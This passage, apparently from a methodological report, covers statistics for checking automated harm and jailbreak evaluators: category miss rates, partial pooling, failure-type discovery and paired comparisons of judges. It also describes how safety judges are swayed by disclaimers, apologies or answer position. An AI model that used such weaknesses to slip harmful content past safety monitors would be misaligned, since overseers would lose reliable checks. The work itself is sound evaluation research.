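Showing that the rates are practically equal would take much more data. In *Skewed Score*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute for checking automated graders, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) suggest defining in advance a range of differences too small to matter and checking whether the whole interval lies inside it. A commonly used range they give would run from about 20% to 27% around FAR.AI's overall miss rate, and none of the five domains' intervals fits inside it.

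### A model of both sets of labels

Dubois and colleagues also describe a more general way to find concentrated disagreement. They fit a regression model to the scores given by humans and automated graders, with one term for the grader, one for the item being graded, and an *interaction* term for each pair of grader and item. The item term measures whether an item gets high scores from everyone. The interaction term measures whether a particular grader scores that item higher or lower than its general strictness would predict. In their simulated example, two models answered each of four questions 25 times. The questions clearly differed in difficulty, but the interactions were close to zero, so the disagreement came from a general difference in strictness rather than from particular questions.

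If harm categories replaced questions, the same model would separate categories with many harmful responses from categories in which the evaluator disagrees with the humans. But with yes-or-no labels, it can overlook a category in which the evaluator errs in both directions. In FAR.AI's chemical domain, humans called 42 responses harmful and the evaluator flagged 39. These totals differ by only three, but the evaluator and the humans disagreed on 13 responses, of which eight were misses and five were false positives. In biology, the evaluator flagged 40 responses with no false positives, and humans called 60 harmful, so the interaction would be large. A team looking for weak categories should therefore fit one model to the misses among harmful responses and another to the false positives among harmless ones.

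### Why a weakness found this way is usually exaggerated

Even when a category really is worse than the others, its observed error rate probably overstates the difference. Suppose the true miss rate is 25% in all five categories and humans have labelled 20 harmful responses in each. On average, the highest of the five observed rates will be about 36% and the lowest about 14%. A team that reported these two rates would show a gap of about 22 points between categories with the same true miss rate.

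Real differences are exaggerated in the same way. Suppose the miss rate is known to be 20% in most categories but is really 30% in one, and the team again has 20 harmful responses from that category. For a p-value below 0.05, the evaluator would have to miss at least eight of the 20, which happens in about 23% of samples. In those samples, the observed miss rate averages 44%. The team would usually overlook the weakness, and when the team did find it, the reported excess would average 24 percentage points instead of the true 10.

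Correcting for multiple comparisons protects against false alarms but makes the exaggeration worse, because only more extreme results pass a stricter test. With a Bonferroni correction for five categories, the evaluator would have to miss at least nine of the 20 for the result to be significant. This happens in about 11% of samples, and the observed miss rate in those samples averages 48%.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of AI evaluations in *HiBayES*, another framework from the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that analysing each domain separately, without using what the domains have in common, overestimates effects and leads to confident conclusions that are unlikely to hold on new data.

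One remedy is to label a fresh sample of responses from the suspected category. Because the team chose the category before seeing the new labels, selection does not inflate the new error rate, and the team has only one comparison to test. This estimate should exclude the old labels, since they led the team to pick the category.

### Partial pooling

If a fresh sample is too expensive, a team can shrink the category estimates towards the average. A *hierarchical model* does this by treating the categories' true error rates as draws from a common distribution, whose average and spread it estimates from all the categories. Each category's estimate then combines its own data with the overall average, an approach called *partial pooling*. Luettgau and colleagues use a Bayesian version that works with the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which keeps estimated rates between 0% and 100%.

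A simpler version, which works with the rates themselves, shows the idea:

pooled estimate = w × category's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

The weight w depends on two sources of variation. One is the sampling error in the category's own rate, with variance p̄(1 − p̄)/n. The other is the real spread of the true rates between categories, with standard deviation τ. The weight is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences:

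w = τ² / [τ² + p̄(1 − p̄)/n] = n / [n + p̄(1 − p̄)/τ²]

The chi-square total gives an estimate of τ. If all five domains had the same miss rate, the total would average 4, one less than the number of domains. FAR.AI's total is 7.6, and the excess corresponds to a τ of about 5.8 percentage points. With p̄ at 23.6%, the last term in the denominator is about 54, which has the same effect as adding to each domain 54 imaginary harmful responses with an average miss rate.

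Biology has 60 harmful responses, so w is 60/114, or 0.53, and its estimated miss rate is 0.53 × 33.3% + 0.47 × 23.6%, or about 29%. Cyber has 44, so w is 0.45 and the estimate rises from 11% to 18%. Pooling keeps the order of the domains but halves the gap between the highest and lowest miss rates, from 22 points to 11. The false positives are more concentrated, so their rates shrink less. The same rough calculation lowers chemistry's false-positive rate from 7.6% to 5.7% and raises biology's from zero to 1.5%, which is more believable than zero.

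Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argued that partial pooling can make corrections such as Bonferroni unnecessary. These corrections usually widen the interval around each estimate without moving the estimate. Partial pooling in a hierarchical model instead moves the estimates towards each other, so extreme values that arose by chance become less extreme. Gelman and colleagues consider this especially useful when groups differ little, because false alarms are then the main worry. Luettgau and colleagues likewise see no need for a correction, because their model estimates all the domains at once.

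The argument works well when there are many groups, but five domains provide little information about τ. FAR.AI's misses are compatible with anything from no real differences between domains to a τ of more than 20 points. A τ of zero would give every domain the same estimate of 24%, while a τ of 20 points would leave biology's at about 33%. A Bayesian model therefore needs a prior for τ, and when there are few errors, that prior largely determines how different the categories look.

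In one of their worked examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts 95% of its weight on values of τ below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or roughly 3.5 points at FAR.AI's average miss rate. Even with τ at the top of that range, biology's estimate would fall to about 26%. The prior hardly affected their own results because they had 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, close to the raw figures. A team with 50 harmful responses per category would need to check how much its estimates change under a wider prior before using one like this.

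Some evidence suggests that hierarchical models do better when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared a hierarchical model with ordinary confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On a benchmark of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. But this stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a prior that pulls estimates toward the average also makes them vary less from sample to sample.

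*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) measured accuracy directly on two public datasets and several partly simulated ones. It studied subgroups formed by combining attributes such as sex and age, which quickly become too small to evaluate separately. A regression model that used the structure shared by the subgroups was considerably more accurate than separate calculations, especially for the smallest subgroups. A team has the same problem when it breaks down an evaluator's errors by both domain and model. FAR.AI's 58 misses would average about six for each of the ten combinations of five domains and two models.

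### How pooling can hide a bad category

The main objection to partial pooling is that it shrinks the estimates for the smallest categories most, and a small category may have the serious problem. *Centers performance for end-stage kidney replacement therapy*, which used a hierarchical model to compare transplant centres, found that the estimates for centres with few patients or rare events moved furthest towards the average. This keeps a few unlucky cases from making a small centre look terrible, but it also makes a small centre that really is terrible look ordinary.

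Suppose FAR.AI had included a sixth domain with only five harmful responses, and the evaluator had missed four of them. With the same τ as before, the domain's own data would get a weight of 5/59, and the pooled estimate of its miss rate would be 28%, slightly below biology's 29%. Re-estimating τ with the new domain included would raise the estimate to only about 36%. But an evaluator with an average miss rate of 24% would miss four or more of five harmful responses only about 1.3% of the time. Correcting for six domains raises that figure to 8%, which is still a strong reason to label more responses in the sixth domain, but someone who saw only the pooled estimate would not know to do so.

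How much the objection matters depends on whether the categories are alike enough to pool. *Use of hierarchical models to evaluate performance of cardiac surgery centres* explains that hierarchical models of hospital performance treat the hospitals as a random sample from a larger population of hospitals. This is reasonable for hospitals that perform the same operation. But harm categories are few, and developers choose them because the subjects differ. If the evaluator can't follow chemical notation, for example, its miss rates on explosives and cyber attacks are poor evidence about its miss rate on chemistry, and pooling would hide the weakness by pulling the chemistry estimate toward the average.

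The two mistakes also have different consequences. Partial pooling usually reduces the average error across all the categories, which suits a team that wants a fair overall picture. A safety team may care more about finding any category in which dangerous responses pass as harmless. It can use the pooled rates to judge how much the categories probably differ, and the raw counts to decide where to label next. A category with four misses in five would then be labeled first, even though its pooled rate looks ordinary.

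## Can reading a few disagreements reveal the kinds of mistake an evaluator makes?

To find out why an evaluator does badly on chemistry, developers read the disagreements and look for similarities. Suppose the invented team reads its evaluator's five misses and notices that three of them open with a disclaimer, such as "for educational purposes only." The team concludes that the evaluator overlooks harm that follows a disclaimer, and starts rewriting the evaluator's instructions.

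This conclusion combines three claims: that the evaluator makes such mistakes, that they are a large share of its errors, and that the disclaimer causes them. One clear case is enough to show that such mistakes happen, if a second reader agrees that the response is harmful and the evaluator misses it again when rerun. Rerunning matters because evaluators can change their verdicts on identical text. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated their comparisons at the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable, GPT-4 Turbo changed its answer 5.7% of the time. Five misses provide much less evidence about how common the mistakes are or what causes them.

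### The chance of seeing a failure type

Let s be a failure type's share of all the evaluator's disagreements, and k the number of disagreements the team reads. Each one belongs to some other type with probability 1 − s. If the disagreements are independent, all k belong to other types with probability (1 − s)^k, so the chance of seeing the type at least once is

1 − (1 − s)^k

| Share of disagreements | 6 read | 10 read | 30 read | 60 read |
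|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 26% | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| 10% | 47% | 65% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 74% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A team has to read 29 disagreements to have a 95% chance of seeing a type of mistake that makes up 10% of them, and 59 for a type that makes up 5%. The number is roughly 3/s, where s is the type's share, which is the rule of three in reverse. FAR.AI's 58 misses after the review would be just about enough to reveal a type that makes up 5% of misses, if they were a random sample of the evaluator's misses.

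These chances apply to one type at a time. If there were ten equally common types, 29 disagreements would include all ten only about 59% of the time. A team may also want to see a type twice before taking it seriously. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) describes a sample-size tool by Fugard and Potts that allows for this. If a type makes up 10% of disagreements, 29 disagreements give an 80% chance of seeing it at least twice.

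It is hard to tell from a few disagreements how common a type of mistake is. If one of the invented team's six disagreements is of a certain type, the Wilson interval for that type's share is 3% to 56%. Rare types also look more common than they are when they appear in a small sample. A type that makes up 5% of all disagreements appears in about a quarter of samples of six, and it makes up at least one in six (17%) of the disagreements in those samples.

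### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The formula needs a value for s, which nobody has for a type that hasn't turned up. The *Good-Turing estimate* avoids this by using only the types already seen. According to Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, Alan Turing developed it while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new type as

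number of types seen exactly once / number of cases read

Suppose a team reads 12 disagreements and sorts them into eight types. Five types appear once, two appear twice and one appears three times. Dividing the number of types that appear once by the number of disagreements gives 5/12, an estimate that about 42% of further disagreements would be of types the team has not seen.

To see why this works, suppose the team had read the same 12 disagreements in a random order. The last one would have had a five-in-12 chance of introducing a new type, because five of the 12 share their type with no other disagreement. The chance for the 13th should be about the same, or slightly lower because the team will have read one more case by then. This makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but the exact formula that Chang and colleagues give for this bias implies that it can't exceed about three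 percentage points with 12 cases.

Chance variation is a much bigger problem. If N₁ is the number of types seen once, N₂ the number seen twice and n the number of cases, Chang and colleagues estimate the standard error as

√(N₁ + 2N₂) / n

The standard error here is √(5 + 4)/12, or 25 percentage points, so the normal interval, cut off at zero, runs from 0% to 91%. Chang and colleagues' interval based on the Poisson distribution runs from 14% to 97%. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, derived a large-sample formula for the squared error, which puts the typical error here at about 22 points. Under their worst-case limit, the typical error could still be about eight points with 100 cases.

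If every type had appeared at least three times, the estimate would be 0% and the normal interval would contain only that value, but the Poisson interval for 12 cases would still reach 31%.

The estimate also depends on how finely the reader divides the types. Splitting one of the types seen twice into two raises the number of types seen once to seven and the estimate to 58%, while merging two of the types seen once lowers the estimate to 25%. Either choice may be reasonable, and the 12 disagreements don't show which is right.

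Related cases cause a further error, because ten misses on the same request are likely to be of the same type and so make a list of types look more complete than it is. Chang and colleagues may have seen something similar when they divided a celebrity's tweets at random into two halves. One half contained more words that were missing from the other half than the interval predicted, possibly because some topics come up in only one tweet. With only a dozen disagreements, the exact figure of 42% means little, but if nearly half of the cases are the only one of their type, the team's list of failure types is probably far from complete.

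### When to stop reading

The usual advice is to keep reading until new cases stop revealing new types of mistake, a point that qualitative researchers call *saturation*. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Q: How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend reading at least 100 records of user sessions with an AI application and continuing as long as they reveal something new. They advise reading the first 30 without suggestions from an AI agent, because its early guesses can bias the reader.

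But these 100 records include sessions in which nothing went wrong. A reader would find about three disagreements in 100 random responses from the invented example. The advice suits applications that fail often. For an evaluator that rarely disagrees with humans, the number of disagreements read is what matters.

In research on interviews, much smaller samples have revealed most of the themes, but one interview can raise many themes, while a disagreement usually illustrates one kind of mistake or perhaps two. Guest and colleagues cite an earlier study of 60 interviews in which 70% of the 114 themes had appeared by the sixth interview and 92% by the twelfth. The first six interviews produced about 80 themes, or about 13 each, so the study doesn't show that 12 disagreements are enough.

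*Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a fixed stopping rule by Francis and colleagues, under which researchers might analyse ten interviews and then stop once three more produce nothing new. Applied to disagreements, this rule would often stop too early. If 30% of disagreements were of types the team had not seen, three in a row would still show nothing new about a third of the time. At 95% confidence, three in a row without a new type show only that new types make up less than 63% of further disagreements. Showing that they make up less than 10% takes 29 in a row.

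Guest and colleagues object to using probability theory to assess saturation, because interviewees are seldom a random sample and researchers can't know beforehand which themes exist or how common they are. Their own method compares the number of new themes in the latest two or three interviews with the number found in the first four to six. They acknowledge that meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee saturation. The objection is weaker for evaluators, because a team can choose responses at random, and the calculation for a run of cases with no new types of mistake doesn't require knowing the types in advance.

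### Resemblances noticed after the fact

If three of five misses contain disclaimers, that may be a coincidence. Responses have many features a reader could notice, such as length, tone, numbered steps, code, a fictional setting or a foreign language. Suppose there are 20 such features, each present in 30% of harmful responses, and none affects the evaluator. If the features occur independently, three or more of the five misses will share at least one feature about 97% of the time, and four or more will about 47% of the time.

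The same problem arises with harm categories fixed in advance, but there the team can correct for the number of categories. When a reader looks for patterns without fixed categories, there is no definite number to correct for, because nobody knows how many features the reader would have found striking. In their paper on *Errudite*, a system for analysing the errors of language software, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) warned that sorting a small sample of errors by hand can lead to biased and incomplete conclusions.

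A feature may also be common among the misses simply because it is common everywhere. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) describes how analysts can mistake a feature found in both successes and failures for the cause of the failures. The invented team can check this by counting disclaimers in the 15 harmful responses that the evaluator caught. It might find this:

| Harmful responses | With disclaimer | Without disclaimer | Total |
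|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Caught | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| **Miss rate** | 25% | 25% | 25% |

About 60% of the harmful responses that the evaluator missed begin with a disclaimer, but so do 60% of those it caught. The evaluator misses a quarter of harmful responses with or without a disclaimer, so the disclaimers don't help the team understand why it fails.

The misses must be compared with the harmful responses that the evaluator caught, not with all agreements. If only nine of the 179 harmless responses on which both sides agreed opened with a disclaimer, the share among all 194 agreements would be 9%, compared with 60% of the misses. That gap would look like strong evidence against the evaluator, but it would only show that harmful responses tend to have disclaimers.

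Suppose instead that only three of the 15 caught responses had a disclaimer. The miss rate would be 50% with a disclaimer and 14% without. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.13 for this difference, even though it looks like a serious weakness and even before allowing for the other features the team might have noticed. The p-value would fall below 0.05 only if no more than one of the 15 caught responses had a disclaimer.

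The remedy is to define the type precisely enough that someone can apply the definition without seeing the evaluator's verdict, and then to test it on new responses. With a looser definition, the reader may count a vague caveat as a disclaimer when the evaluator missed the response and overlook it when the evaluator caught it. The original five misses can't be used in the test, because the definition was written to fit them. Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure type that a team wants a language model to detect, with 40% to 45% of them reserved for one final test.

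*TACRED Revisited* (2020) used a similar approach to study errors in software that extracts relationships from sentences. It turned each suspected type of error into a condition and collected every example that met the condition, including those the software had handled correctly. It kept a suspected type only if the error rate in that group was above average. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) also checks proposed error patterns against correctly handled cases, and keeps those with little evidence as narrow hypotheses.

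### Error rates by type of response

Sorting responses into types before looking at the verdicts makes it possible to calculate an error rate for each type, because the total number of responses of that type is known. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) did this in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* with 204 human-labelled responses from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. They used six types that evaluators often misjudge, with 34 responses of each. Responses of four types do not fulfil the harmful request, and responses of the other two do.

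The table shows how many of the 34 responses each evaluator misjudged. Three of the evaluators use a small language model to judge whether the response complies with the request. The fourth searches for a refusal phrase at the start of the response. The language models' counts are averages over three runs.

| Type of response | Qwen | Ministral | Gemma | Phrase search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Generic refusal | 1 | 0 | 13 | 2 |
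| Specific refusal | 0 | 0.3 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Incoherent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Incomplete, but fulfils the request | 27 | 22.7 | 9 | 0 |
| Substantive, fulfils the request | 25 | 28 | 10.3 | 4 |

The Qwen and Gemma judges made a similar number of errors, 54 and 48, so they agreed with humans about equally often. But almost all of Qwen's errors were misses, while more than half of Gemma's were refusals that it counted as successful jailbreaks. Both judges used the same prompt, so a list of one evaluator's failure types may not apply after the underlying model changes.

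With 34 responses per type, only large differences are reliable. The Wilson interval is 24% to 55% for Gemma's 13 errors on generic refusals and 0.5% to 15% for Qwen's single error. Even a type with no errors could have a true error rate of up to 10%. Because the groups are the same size, these counts also can't show which mistakes are most common in practice, since that depends on how often each type of response occurs.

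The apparent weak spots also depend on how errors are scored. Davis and colleagues tested the StrongREJECT rubric, which scores each response from 0 to 1. Its scores for refusals were wrong by about 0.3 on average, which suggests a weakness. But none exceeded the 0.5 threshold, so the rubric never counted a refusal as a jailbreak. With Gemma, its verdicts were wrong on about 28 of the 34 substantive answers, and every error was a miss.

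If an evaluator works in several steps, a team can also look for the step that fails. Davis and colleagues' method uses only the response to reconstruct the request it would answer, then checks whether the reconstruction matches the original request. On the two types of response that fulfil the request, about two thirds of the method's error came from responses whose reconstruction another language model judged to be wrong. FAR.AI's misses could likewise be sorted by which of the three scores fell below its threshold. These types of miss would be defined before anyone read a response, and the denominator would include every harmful response.

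### Testing a cause with controlled pairs

Even on fresh responses, a higher miss rate among responses with disclaimers would not prove that disclaimers cause misses. Disclaimers may be more common in long technical answers, and the length may cause the misses. A direct test is to change only the disclaimer and see whether the verdict changes.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment with apologies, in which the judges compared each response with an altered copy of itself, was one of five tests of features they considered irrelevant to safety, which they call *artifacts*. In three others, they added a fake authoritative source, added a closing offer of further help (which they call *halo*), or had a language model reword the response at greater length. In the fifth, they swapped the order in which the judge saw the two responses. For the other four artifacts, they ran each comparison in both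 orders and averaged the results, so that a preference for the first or second position would not distort them.

In a second test, closer to normal use, the judges compared responses from two different models. The researchers then added an artifact to all of one model's responses and measured how far that model's win rate moved. These are the lowest and highest results among the 11 judges, in percentage points:

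| Artifact | Against an altered copy | Change in a model's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Apology | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Position | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |
| Fake source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer wording | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Closing offer of help | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |

A positive number means that the judge favoured the altered response or, for position, the first response. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for apologies was 97 points when the content was otherwise identical, but only 15 when the content differed. The effect of position was often larger when the content differed, perhaps because judges easily recognise two nearly identical responses as a tie. An effect measured on artificial pairs can therefore be much larger or smaller in ordinary use.

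How often a judge agreed with humans did not predict how well it resisted artifacts. Llama 3 70B had one of the highest rates of agreement with humans, at 71%, but favoured apologetic copies by 66 points. Command R Plus agreed with humans only 62% of the time, yet apologies barely affected its judgments in either test. A panel of three judges, chosen partly because their biases offset each other, was less sensitive to artifacts than most single judges, but apologies and position still affected its judgments.

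These judges chose the safer of two responses, so the results do not show how often an apology would change a verdict from harmful to not harmful. Some of the artifacts may also be relevant to safety. A fake source can make misinformation more convincing, so a judge may be right to choose the unaltered copy as safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant treat this preference as an unexplained bias.

A team that edits responses should therefore check that humans would give both versions the same label. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) made neutral edits to papers, such as switching from American to British spelling, alongside edits that damaged the reasoning. One of its authors inspected ten papers for each kind of neutral edit and found that all had kept their meaning. With only ten papers checked per kind, up to about a quarter of such edits could still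 change the meaning. Testing harm evaluators with both neutral and damaging edits is a good idea too. For example, adding a disclaimer to working instructions should leave the verdict unchanged, while removing the instructions and keeping the disclaimer should change it.

The hypothetical team could take a random sample of harmful responses and run the evaluator on each one with and without a disclaimer. It should not edit only the misses, because some of them are borderline and might flip after any small change. Suppose the verdicts differ for six pairs, and the evaluator misses the version with the disclaimer every time. If the disclaimer had no effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go in either direction, so the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%. Six changed verdicts from a planned experiment can therefore be fairly good evidence that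 the disclaimer causes misses, while six disagreements found by reading cannot.

The experiment still doesn't show how many of the evaluator's ordinary misses are due to disclaimers, because that also depends on how often harmful responses contain them. If adding a disclaimer raises the miss rate by 20 percentage points, and natural disclaimers have the same effect as added ones, then disclaimers account for about 12 points of the 25% miss rate when 60% of harmful responses have one, but only 1 point when 5% do. In the second case, rewriting the evaluator's instructions to deal with disclaimers would leave almost all of the misses in place.

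## When is one evaluator shown to be better than another?

A team may want to know whether rewriting its evaluator's instructions improved it, or which of two published evaluators is better. In either case, the team can run both evaluators on the same labelled responses and compare their error rates. Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap, as many people do, doesn't account for both evaluators having judged the same responses.

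Each response falls into one of four groups: both evaluators are right, both are wrong, only the first is wrong, or only the second is wrong. The first two groups affect both error counts equally, so only the last two can show which evaluator is better. Statisticians call the responses in those two groups *discordant pairs*. When there are only two possible verdicts, these are the responses on which the evaluators disagree.

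### McNemar's test

Let b be the number of responses on which only the first evaluator errs, and c the number on which only the second does. If the evaluators are equally accurate, each discordant response is equally likely to be either kind, like the toss of a fair coin. With n = b + c discordant responses, the probability that the first evaluator is wrong on exactly x of them is C(n, x)/2^n. *McNemar's exact test* adds these probabilities from zero up to the smaller of b and c, then doubles the sum because either evaluator could have been the better one:

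p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, min(b, c))] / 2^n

Suppose a second evaluator judges the invented team's 200 responses. It gets five of the first evaluator's six errors right, repeats the sixth and makes no others. The p-value is 2/2^5, or 0.063, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the second evaluator also gets the sixth right, the p-value is 2/2^6, or 0.031. Because the first evaluator made only six errors, the test can show that the second is better only if the second makes none on this set.

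*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared an AI judge with human judges in 48 conditions, with at most eight audio clips in each. Intervals that treated the two sets of verdicts as independent indicated a difference in seven conditions. McNemar's exact test, which pairs the verdicts on each clip, found a significant difference in only two of these. In both, one judge had flagged all eight clips and the other none.

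The exact test is strict. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The rate averaged 2.0%, although the test allows 5%. They advise against ever reporting the exact version and recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value (when b and c differ). For a split of five to nothing, this lowers the p-value from 0.063 to 0.031. The mid-p version's false-alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5% in these scenarios, but it isn't guaranteed to stay within 5% in others. A team that needs a guaranteed limit on false alarms may still prefer the exact version, but should choose between the two versions before seeing the results.

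The number of discordant pairs matters more than the number of responses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared ways of prompting AI judges on 400 items and estimated that a test needs roughly 40 to 50 discordant pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. That estimate is about right if the better judge is right in about 70% of those pairs, but detecting a smaller advantage would require more pairs.

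### Mu's comparison of six evaluators

Mu ran six jailbreak evaluators on two human-labelled sets, one of 400 responses and one of 330. JADES had the highest accuracy on both, and StrongREJECT came second. JADES splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. On the 400 responses, JADES was 92.3% accurate (31 errors) and StrongREJECT was 89.5% accurate (42 errors).

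Whether that gap could easily be chance depends on how many errors the two evaluators share, and the published accuracies don't reveal this. If StrongREJECT also made all 31 of JADES's errors, there are 11 discordant responses, all in JADES's favour, and the exact p-value is 0.001. If they share none, there are 73, split 42 to 31, and the p-value is 0.24. The same calculation for the other set, and for both together, gives:

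| Responses | JADES errors | StrongREJECT errors | p if all JADES errors are shared | p if none are shared | Shared errors needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 31 | 42 | 0.001 | 0.24 | 24 of 31 |
| 330 | 16 | 23 | 0.016 | 0.34 | 15 of 16 |
| Both sets | 47 | 65 | under 0.001 | 0.11 | 19 of 47 |

If the evaluators erred independently, they would share only about three errors on the 400 responses. The real number is probably higher, because some responses are hard for any evaluator and because Mu ran both methods on the same language model. But the accuracies alone don't show whether the number reaches 24. Publishing the two discordant counts, or each evaluator's verdict on each response, would show whether it does.

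Some gaps are large enough to be statistically significant even without the paired counts. On the 330 responses, JADES made 16 errors and the JailbreakBench prompt made 48. Even if none of these errors were on the same responses, the p-value would be below 0.001. Other gaps are too small to be significant, however many errors the two evaluators share. Mu's scores for the same set imply that JADES missed six of the 73 successful jailbreaks and StrongREJECT missed eight. With a difference of two misses, the exact p-value can't be lower than 0.5.

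JADES beat StrongREJECT on both sets, but if the two were equally good, the same one would still come out ahead both times about half the time. The consistent order is better evidence that the six evaluators differ, which the JailbreakBench result already shows. If all six were equally good, the same two would finish first and second, in the same order, only about one time in 30. But this doesn't suggest that JADES is better than StrongREJECT. The second set helps more with comparing these two by adding discordant responses. With both sets together, the two evaluators would need to share only 40% of JADES's errors for the difference to be significant. A reader who picked out these two after seeing all the results should also correct for the 15 possible pairs.

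The second set also guards against bias towards an evaluator tested on its own data. Mu points out that each set comes from work that also introduced one of the six evaluators. The 400 responses come from the work that introduced JADES, so the set and the evaluator may reflect the same idea of a successful jailbreak. The 330 responses come from the work that introduced JailMeter, so JADES's lead on them can't be due to this kind of bias. JailMeter finished behind at least three other evaluators on its own set.

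### Testing a revised evaluator on the labels that shaped it

Suppose the invented team reads its six disagreements, rewrites the evaluator's instructions, and runs the new version on the same 200 responses, and it now agrees with the raters on all of them. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.031, but the coin-toss argument no longer applies, because the team wrote the new instructions to get those six responses right. In the extreme case, the instructions could list the six responses with their correct labels, which would produce perfect agreement on this set without improving the evaluator on any other responses.

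Rerunning only the six disagreements is even more misleading. Suppose all the errors come from 12 borderline responses, and the evaluator has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It gets about six wrong on the first run. After a rewording that has no real effect, it will get about three of those six right, so the team sees about three errors fixed and none added. It would also get about three of the other six wrong, but the team doesn't rerun those. Having humans review only the disagreements is one-sided in the same way.

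A validation set also becomes less reliable when a team tries several prompts and keeps the best. Suppose every prompt has a true miss rate of 25%, and the team tests each on 20 harmful responses. If the prompts err independently, the lowest observed miss rate will average 14% with five prompts and 11% with ten, less than half the true rate. Prompts for the same model usually share many errors, which reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best of ten would still look about 10 percentage points better than it is.

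This overestimate is known as the *winner's curse*. It applies to choosing a prompt even though nobody trains the model on the labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) compares choosing a prompt to tuning the settings of a trained classifier, because both favour candidates that were lucky on those labels. Keeping the labels secret doesn't prevent this bias. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies leaderboards of language models, notes that it also affects private benchmarks because it comes from sampling noise.

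If some prompts really are better, picking the top scorer still helps, but less than its score suggests. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when the team selects on fresh labels:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores across prompts, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. κ is the average maximum of n standard normal draws, where n is the number of prompts, and is about 1.54 for ten prompts. Suppose the prompts' true miss rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and sampling error on 20 harmful responses has a standard deviation of 9.7 points. Then σ is √(5² + 9.7²), or 10.9 points, and h² is 0.21. The best of ten prompts will seem about 17 points better than the average prompt, but only about 3.5 points of that will be real.

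Teams that revise an evaluator repeatedly and keep each change that raises the score face a related problem. In an example from the same paper, a change actually makes the evaluator worse by one standard error of the change's measured effect. Such a change will still raise the score about 16% of the time, and when it does, the new version will look better than the old one by about half a standard error on average.

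The remedy is to test the final version once, on labels that were not used to write or choose it. The old set can still be used for development. Setting aside half of the invented team's 200 responses would leave only about ten harmful ones for the test, so the team will probably need new labels.

A team that only wants to know which of two versions of an evaluator is better can find out with relatively few human labels. It can run both versions on thousands of unlabelled responses and have humans label a random sample of those on which the verdicts differ, so that every label counts towards the test. If humans side with the new version on 40 of 60 such responses, the exact p-value is about 0.01. Raters should not know which version gave which verdict. The result doesn't provide an error rate for either version, because the raters see none of the responses on which the versions agree.

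### Can an evaluator replace a human rater?

An evaluator can beat its rivals and still be worse than the people it is supposed to replace. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test for this. It needs several raters who have labelled the same random sample, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. For each response, calculate the share of the remaining raters who agree with the evaluator, and the share who agree with the rater left out.
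2. Calculate how often the evaluator does at least as well as that rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the evaluator. Ties count for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the evaluator's figure is higher than the rater's minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of automated labels. The suggested ε is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for each rater and correct for the number of tests. The evaluator passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

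Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters, because with two there is no consensus to compare against. The t-test needs at least 30 responses. In their experiments, 50 to 100 were usually enough, though an ε of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six language models they tried passed with some form of prompting.

The allowance is generous when harm is rare. Suppose three perfect raters label the invented team's 200 responses, and the evaluator never flags anything. It ties with the left-out rater on the 180 harmless responses and loses on the 20 harmful ones, so its figure is 90% and the rater's is 100%. The 10-point gap is within an ε of 0.2, or even 0.15, so this useless evaluator passes. Calderon and colleagues found a similar problem in ratings of how consistent summaries were with their source. Humans gave the top score 89% of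 the time, and the one model that passed also gave it most of the time. They offer a version of the test that reweights the responses to correct for this imbalance, and a team validating a harm evaluator should use it.

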